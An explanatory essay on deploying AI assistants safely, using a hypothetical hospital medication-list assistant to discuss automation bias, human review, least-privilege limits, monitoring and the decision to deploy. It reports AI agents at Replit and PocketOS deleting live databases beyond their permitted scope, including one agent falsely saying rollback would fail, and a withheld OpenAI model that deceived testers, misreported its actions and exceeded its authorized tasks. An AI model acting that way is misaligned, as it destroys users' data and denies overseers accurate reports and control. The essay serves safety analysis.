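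The hospital needs to know whether the checking model and the pharmacist together miss at most 10 of the 400 errors that reach them, or 2.5%. By the rule of three, it could show this with 120 such errors if none of them got past both checks. But it would take about 300,000 lists to produce 120 such errors, as many as it would take to test the whole system. Somebody would also have to find all 120 without relying on either check. The hospital could save time by planting errors in correct lists, but these would be errors somebody had thought of, so they might be easier to spot than the ones that have been getting through.

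## Adding human review and limits on what the system may do

How many errors a pharmacist catches depends on how the hospital organises the review and how often the AI assistant is wrong. A reviewer can't help if an agent acts before anyone checks its work, so organisations also restrict what agents can do.

### What a reviewer needs

The pharmacist needs the cardiologist's letter, and enough time to read it, to notice that a medication list still includes a heart drug the cardiologist has stopped. Extra time won't help if the pharmacist sees only the assistant's summary and the summary omits the change. The pharmacist must also be able to recognise that "stop the beta blocker" refers to the bisoprolol on the list, and have the authority to hold the list back while the ward is waiting for the bed.

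Meeting these conditions takes a lot of staff time. If a pharmacist takes 15 minutes to write a list and five to check one, checking all of the hospital's million lists takes about 83,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 50 people. That is a third of the time needed to write them all by hand. The check would be more independent if the pharmacist wrote a list before seeing the assistant's version, but then the assistant would save no time.

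### Why rare errors are hard to catch

In the layered example, 400 harmful errors a year get past retrieval and the rule checks, or one in every 2,500 lists. A pharmacist reviewing lists full-time would see about eight of these errors a year. A reviewer who approved every list without reading it would be right 99.96% of the time, so the hospital could not tell careful reviewers from careless ones by counting correct decisions.

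False alarms may lead doctors to pay less attention to the pharmacist's calls about real errors. If the pharmacist wrongly questions 1% of the correct lists, doctors will receive about 25 unnecessary calls for every harmful error the pharmacist encounters.

The hospital could plant a known error in one list in 100 and remove it before the list reaches a patient. Each pharmacist would then see about 200 planted errors a year. That would be enough to give them practice and to produce a usable estimate of the share of errors they catch, although real errors may be harder to spot.

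Experiments on human review have used error rates far higher than one in 2,500. In the three main experiments described below, between 30% and 57% of the scored or later suggestions were wrong. These experiments show how people respond to bad suggestions, but not how many errors a pharmacist would catch at the lower rate. The pharmacist would probably catch a smaller share, having little reason to expect an error in any particular list.

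### How people respond to wrong suggestions

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studied this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether an AI system had picked out the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

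Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They missed more errors than participants who only had to mark a suggestion as wrong. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66%.

Failing to catch a wrong dose is usually worse for a hospital than questioning a correct one. The hospital could therefore let pharmacists flag a doubtful line with one click and have a colleague work out the correction.

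The kind of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors like swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. Beck and colleagues also found that people sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured it. The participants were online workers, so trained pharmacists might do better.

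Training does not remove the problem, however. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

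About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered the faulty recommendations averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered error-free ones averaged 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The faulty advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if those cases account for the whole gap, it lowered scores on them by about 28 points.

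Experienced reviewers are somewhat less likely to be misled by an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists do better than they would have alone.

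*Black Box Warning* cites an older study in which faulty alerts from prescribing software increased the total number of prescribing errors.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer questions about skin disease, then showed them a model's answer with its sources and let them change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

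The harmful changes mostly happened when a source seemed to support the model. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random, so doctors who already found the model's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Even so, a pharmacist might well check a wrong line less carefully if it links to a genuine letter.

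People do not always copy what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classification program could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed if the chatbot had been wrong.

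### Members of the public using chatbots

A person can also lose correct information that a model would have provided. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about a medical problem someone might face at home, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever method they normally would, which was often an internet search.

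When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without an assigned chatbot did significantly better than those using the models at naming conditions and about as well at choosing what to do.

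In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of all conversations, and users often left such a condition out of their final answer even when the model had mentioned it. Users also had little ability to pick out the good suggestions. Of the conditions that the models suggested, 34% were right, compared with 39% of the users' final choices.

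The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients gave better results than tests with people and were poor predictors of how people would do. So a developer would need to test a newer chatbot with real users to know whether the problem had gone away.

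In the hospital, patients can still help by reporting which medicines they actually take. Asking them to judge whether a dose is safe would be much less useful.

### Keeping skills and designing better reviews

Relying on the assistant could gradually weaken the skills pharmacists need to check it. If the assistant writes nearly every list, new pharmacists will get little practice writing one, and experienced pharmacists may fall out of practice. Beck and colleagues provide only indirect evidence for this, citing a study in which working with AI improved people's immediate performance but left them less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone. That study concerns motivation, so it does not establish that skill declined.

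The hospital could guard against this loss by having pharmacists write 2% of the lists without the assistant. At 15 minutes each, these 20,000 lists would take 5,000 hours a year, or the work of about three people. The hospital could also compare the pharmacists' lists with the assistant's versions to find errors that ordinary review had missed.

A well-designed warning can help reviewers decide what to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors, who could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three models from different families supplied the ratings.

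Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit in a hospital could be smaller, because the three rating models might make the same mistakes as the assistant and show a green light beside a wrong dose. Errors that researchers write deliberately may be easier for other models to detect than errors the assistant makes.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations. It also describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. However, the doctor and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either arrangement.

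### Limits that software enforces

To limit the harm an agent can do before anyone reviews its work, engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. The hospital assistant needs to read one patient's records and write a draft list, but not to delete records or open those of other patients.

Ordinary software should enforce these permissions. Instructing the model not to delete anything makes deletion less likely, but the records system can block every deletion request, whatever text the model generates. Permissions do not prevent harmful actions that the system allows. The assistant must be able to write doses to do its job, so it can still write a wrong one.

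For actions that are hard to reverse, the software can wait for a person to confirm. Suppose each list takes 100 steps, and only the last step sends it to the patient's pharmacy. If each confirmation takes ten seconds, confirming only that step would take about 2,800 hours a year for a million lists. Confirming every step would take about 280,000 hours, more than it would take to write all the lists by hand. People asked to confirm so many harmless steps would also be likely to approve the dangerous one out of habit.

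A program can check some actions before they happen. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) is about silent failures, in which a command appears to work but does not do what the agent was supposed to do. For example, an agent might enter a valid code for the wrong drug. A check that compared the code with the drug's name could stop the change and report an error for someone to correct. Such checks can take little computation because they need no further calls to a language model.

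Checks on what a system may do can be too narrow. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, includes tasks based on reported vulnerabilities in which a list of permitted commands did not match what those commands could do when run. A hospital that allowed an "update record" command would need to know whether the command could erase a record by replacing it with a blank one.

Developers can also reduce the damage from an agent's mistakes by keeping test systems separate from live ones, so that the agent can experiment on copies of the data. They can keep backups and a rollback function, which restores a system to an earlier state. The backups need to be stored where the agent cannot delete them.

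### How agents deleted two live databases

In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which was supposed to prevent any changes. His company, SaaStr, says he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. It also says the development and live versions of the application shared one database, which he had not expected.

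The agent generated a message saying that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. It also generated an explanation that it had "panicked" after seeing empty results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible but incorrect account of its behaviour.

Separate databases would have confined the deletion to test data. Read-only access to the live database would also have protected the live data, and a confirmation step enforced by software would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy.

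A similar accident in April 2026 shows why having some limits isn't enough. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and its backups.

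PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the agent used an access token, a kind of digital key, that also worked on the live system. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, said that the cloud provider, Railway, allowed one command to delete the data without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. He blamed these arrangements more than the model.

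| Limit | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent could change live data. | The agent's token worked on both test and live systems. |
| Separate test and live systems | Both used one database. | They were separate, but the token gave access to both. |
| Enforced confirmation | The software did not stop the deletion to ask. | One command deleted the data without confirmation. |
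| Backups and rollback | Lemkin restored the data. | The same command deleted the backups. |

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* says the data was eventually recovered, but cautions that some details of the incident came from the chatbot's own account. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have made recovery much simpler.

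### How organisations restrict agents in use

Many organisations already limit how much their agents do alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. In the survey, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Such frequent checks can stop errors from building up over a long task.

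The interviewed teams restricted agents in several other ways. Some agents that investigate faults in computer systems can only write reports, which engineers then act on. Others make changes in an isolated copy of the system, where a program checks the changes before they go live. One agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, in a fixed order. Agents that serve customers often need a person's approval at critical steps.

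Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up some capability in exchange for control. Their study does not measure how many failures the restrictions prevent, and three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark for their agents. The researchers studied teams that were willing to take part. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so the typical number of steps may have changed since.

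### What the limits cost

Each restriction makes the hospital assistant slower or less useful. If it can only read records, staff must copy the list into the system, which takes time and can introduce new errors. If a pharmacist must approve every list, a patient who is ready to leave at night may have to wait until morning. A delay can be dangerous if the patient needs an antibiotic.

Rollback also has drawbacks. If the hospital restores last night's backup at five in the afternoon, it loses everything staff have entered that day, including newly discovered allergies, unless it has another copy. Staff notice a deleted database almost immediately, but they might not notice one wrong dose for months, and by then every recent backup may contain the same mistake.

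Some actions cannot be undone. Correcting a list in the hospital's records does not reverse the bleeding caused by a tablet the patient has already taken. Holding every list for an hour would help only if somebody found the error in that time. An emergency reactor shutdown may have to happen within seconds, so even a short wait for confirmation could cause the accident the system is meant to prevent.

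## Deciding whether to deploy, and watching the system afterwards

Reviews and restrictions take time and still let some errors through, so the hospital has to decide whether to use the assistant and how much freedom to give it. That depends on what the hospital would do without it. It could keep using the doctors' current lists, but a clearer form or an extra technician might prevent more errors than the assistant for less money.

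The hospital also has to state the conditions that its evidence covers, for example adult patients, letters in English and the current records system. Pharmacists would write the lists for everyone else. Pan and colleagues recommend writing down these conditions, the system's purpose, the definition of failure, the test results, the monitoring plan and the known limits before giving the system more autonomy.

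### One error rate in three roles

Version B gets one list in 1,000 wrong, or about 1,000 a year. In this example, any of these errors could injure a patient, and the doctors who now write the lists make 40 harmful errors a year.

The assistant could act as an adviser. The doctor and the assistant each write their own list, and a program flags any difference. Suppose this exposes 30 of the doctors' 40 errors but also raises about 1,000 false alarms a year, because the assistant's list is sometimes wrong. At five minutes each, checking the false alarms takes about 83 hours. If doctors wrongly change their list in response to 1% of them, 10 new errors reach patients.

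Alternatively, the assistant could write the lists, either for a pharmacist to approve or with no review at all.

| Role | What happens to the 1,000 wrong lists | Harmful errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | There are none | 40 |
| Adviser | Doctors reject 99% of the false alarms | 20 |
| Supervised writer | Pharmacists catch 80% of the errors | 200 |
| Unsupervised writer | All of them reach patients | 1,000 |

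With the same error rate, the assistant halves the number of harmful errors when it advises doctors but multiplies it by 25 in the other role. Even as an adviser, it needs a trial before deployment. If doctors accepted just 3% of its false alarms, they would make 30 new errors, cancelling out the 30 it prevented, and people in experiments have accepted wrong suggestions far more often than that.

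Pan and colleagues would limit early use to tasks where a person confirms the result, such as finding records of similar faults. They would not let the system take irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice.

### Medical advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient. They began with 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to protect the patients' identities. Three physicians then rated every plausible action in each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. A system made a severe error if it recommended an action that all three considered severely harmful, or left out one that all three considered vital.

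Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a doctor to notice because incomplete advice can look complete.

The percentages were calculated as if a doctor would follow the advice as a complete plan. The grading program was also strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The cases were puzzling outpatient problems, so the results may not apply to emergencies or hospital wards.

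Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems. But few patients have to choose between a chatbot and nothing, so a general physician is a fairer comparison. Wu and colleagues made that comparison in a randomised study of 101 general physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Their plans were better when they could use AI.

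Even so, physicians with AI scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out good recommendations from the model. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model.

This is good evidence for giving AI advice to a general physician whose patient would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but weaker evidence for letting the AI decide alone. The researchers had added missing details that someone in a clinic would have to ask for, and they scored written plans, not patients' health.

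Patients who consult a chatbot directly are less likely to spot bad advice. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. An answer that a physician would consider safe can still fail to help a patient who leaves out a symptom or misunderstands the reply, as happened in the Oxford experiment.

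The same paper cites a study in which language models acting as judges barely agreed with one another on absolute scores, although each was consistent with itself. The grading program that Wu and colleagues used agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, probably because it only had to match each answer to a list of actions that physicians had already rated. A hospital that wants a model to grade its AI assistant's errors should therefore have experts write the criteria first.

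### Industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as pumping water through a treatment plant. The main guidance on using AI there is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight partner agencies in December 2025. It advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need.

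The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because such AI can hallucinate and may not be reliable enough. The advice is voluntary and based more on the technology's general weaknesses than on measured failure rates.

The agencies do accept AI in other roles. In their example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead so that staff can plan repairs. The main risk they list is that staff replace equipment too early. If the system misses a failure, the plant is no worse off than before, as long as staff continue their ordinary inspections. An AI system that changes the controls directly is more dangerous, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They therefore advise limiting active control without human involvement and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual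 operation.

They also want operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose ten of 1,000 generators are about to fail. A system that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of healthy machines would raise nine true alarms and about 20 false ones. Staff may start to ignore the alarms if about two in three are false.

### Autonomous weapons

A system can be unreliable because it acts wrongly or because it fails to act. Both concerns came up in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of these, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

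Anthropic argued that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. It did not reject the weapons on principle, and accepted that they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic says the department did not accept its offer to work together to make the systems more reliable.

In March 2026 the Department of War barred Anthropic's products from its supply chain. It feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

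A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one in September to uphold the ban. A month earlier, a court in California had ruled for Anthropic on a related measure under a different law. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, and the department has stopped using its products.

The appeals court had to decide only whether the department's concern was reasonable, so its ruling is not evidence of how often Claude would refuse an order. Both sides could be right about the risks. A weapon might attack the wrong people on one occasion and fail to defend its own side on another, and training a model to refuse less often could reduce failures to defend but increase attacks on the wrong people. Better testing could measure how often each failure happens, but it could not settle the whole dispute, because reliability means doing what developers and users intend, and here they intended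 different things.

### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

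Yet the model was better at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less likely than before to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and getting it to push through obstacles. If the hospital assistant lacked permission to open a record, a less persistent model might give up and tell a pharmacist, while a more persistent one might look for another way to open it.

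OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, so withholding the new model deprived users only of an improvement. Caution therefore had a smaller downside than it would for a product with no predecessor. The reported reasons for withholding the model do not include failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how far it fell short of OpenAI's standard or whether that standard was appropriate.

### When test results stop applying

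A test result describes one version of a system, used by certain people in certain conditions. If the provider updates the model, the hospital has a different system. A small change to the prompt can also affect performance. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged complete answers, the general-purpose models improved but the clinical tools got worse.

How people access a model can also affect its results. Wu and colleagues tested some products both by hand and through a direct software connection, and the manual scores were lower in every comparison. The two rounds took place at different times, so an update could explain some of the difference. Either way, a hospital that tests a model through a direct connection cannot assume the same performance from the version its doctors open in a browser.

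The evidence for deploying a system can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. A new guideline can make a stored document wrong, or a children's ward can start using an assistant that the hospital tested on adults. Pharmacists may check less carefully after a year without a serious error. CISA and its partners warn of "drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as its inputs come to differ from its training data.

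Frequent model updates can prevent the hospital from finishing its test. The hospital needs 300,000 lists without a harmful error to show that the assistant meets its target, which takes 3.6 months of ordinary use. If the provider changes the model every two months, the hospital writes only about 167,000 lists with each version. The hospital could ask the provider to keep one version available for longer, or test each new version on old patient records before switching.

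Pan and colleagues advise documenting each change and retesting whatever it may have affected. A new model requires repeating the whole test, but a quick look is enough for a new typeface on the printed list.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index, an annual review of the field, recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase in two years. Assuming reporting stayed the same, the number of incidents per use fell by about 19% if people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2023, but rose by about 62% if use grew by only half.

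Reporting probably changed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people notice and report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns against using its counts to estimate how common failures are or how risky a company's products are. Companies that disclose more incidents appear in it more often, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

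Pan and colleagues show the problem with records from California, where companies testing driverless cars had to report every time a car left autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement. The figures cover December 2017 to November 2019. The mileages in the table are calculated from the other two columns.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Approximate miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2,700,000 |
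| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1,280,000 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 98,000 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 191,000 |

Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but its rate per mile was about one-seventh of Zoox's. Even the rate doesn't measure danger, because a disengagement is not a crash, and a car can do something hazardous without anyone taking over.

When nobody records use directly, researchers estimate it from other data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the use of deepfake software from the number of people who have bookmarked it on GitHub, a website for sharing code. This figure may be good enough to suggest a trend, but people who bookmark a program may never run it. A hospital can log every list, so it does not need to estimate use.

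### Monitoring the hospital assistant

The hospital first records every list the assistant writes, along with the ward, the kind of patient and the versions of the model, prompt, documents and tools used. Without this record, it could not tell whether three errors on the kidney ward came from 300 lists or 30,000.

When staff find an error, they record how serious it was. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk:

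risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

This kind of average can hide a disaster. If a misspelled name counts as 1 and a fatal dose as 1,000, then 1,000 misspellings count as much as one fatal dose. Pan and colleagues point out that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. The hospital should therefore keep a separate failure rate for each level of severity.

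The hospital then has to notice when an error rate changes, but the most serious errors are too rare to give an early warning. If harmful errors doubled from 10 a year to 20, the hospital would expect to see 10 in the first six months instead of 5. But even if the rate had not changed, it would see 10 or more in six months about 3% of the time.

Corrections by pharmacists provide a much faster signal. If they catch 80% of Version B's 1,000 wrong lists, they correct about 67 a month. A doubling to 133 would stand out within weeks. But a fall in corrections could mean the assistant has improved or the pharmacists have stopped checking, so the hospital also needs to plant known errors to find out which.

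Trends are harder to detect when errors arrive in clusters. In the California data, Waymo's disengagements per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly totals varied so much that this could easily be chance. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, which was too much to put down to chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right course for Waymo was to keep monitoring rather than claim progress.

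The hospital should match its response to the severity of the problem it finds. Pan and colleagues describe responses that range from recording more detail, through pausing the system, asking for human confirmation or blocking an action, to isolating the system completely. CISA and its partners advise operators to decide in advance how poor performance must be before they go back to a system without AI. To be able to go back, the hospital needs to keep enough people who can write lists by hand.

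Staff also need to find the cause of an error before they correct it. If the assistant copied a wrong dose from an old guideline, removing the guideline will do more good than changing the model.

Finally, the hospital has to test whether the correction worked. Suppose the assistant had made harmful errors in 1% of lists for chemotherapy patients, who receive about 1,000 lists a year. By the rule of three, the hospital would need 300 new chemotherapy lists without an error to show that the rate had fallen, which would take almost four months. It could find out sooner by testing the assistant on old records. It should also rerun cases the assistant used to get right, in case the correction caused new errors.

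### Deploying too early and waiting too long

The benefits of deployment are often immediate and easy to count, while the harms are scattered. Checking a list takes a third as long as writing one, so having the assistant write lists under supervision would save about 167,000 hours a year, the work of some 100 people. The finance department would see the saving in its first annual accounts. In the earlier example, the same arrangement caused 160 more harmful errors a year than doctors did, but these would be spread among a million patients, many of them already ill, and staff might never connect them to the assistant.

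Customers can add to the pressure. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports that the US government threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract unless the company allowed unrestricted use of its technology. People may also start using AI before anyone has tested it for their purpose. According to a figure that Wu and colleagues cite, 66% of American physicians use language models. If a hospital refuses to provide an assistant, its staff may consult chatbots that nobody monitors.

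Withholding a good system also does harm. Wu and colleagues ask critics of medical AI "compared with what?", and point out that many patients have little access to specialists. So a tool that misses a vital test in 3% of cases could greatly help patients at a remote clinic but worsen care in a hospital where a specialist is nearby.

Even a system that is probably better may not be worth deploying. Suppose the hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant would cut harmful errors from 40 a year to 20, and a 20% chance that an undiscovered fault would raise them to 200. On average, deployment would prevent 0.8 × 20 = 16 errors a year and cause 0.2 × 160 = 32, so the hospital should wait.

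Good monitoring could reverse that decision. If the hospital noticed the fault within a month and switched the assistant off, the expected harm in the first year would fall from 32 errors to fewer than three, while the expected benefit would stay at 16. Starting on a single ward would reduce the harm further, but the hospital would take longer to notice a rare fault.

This argument works only when the hospital can detect errors quickly and each one harms few people. With an autonomous weapon or a reactor's controls, the first serious error could be catastrophic, and monitoring would reveal the fault too late.
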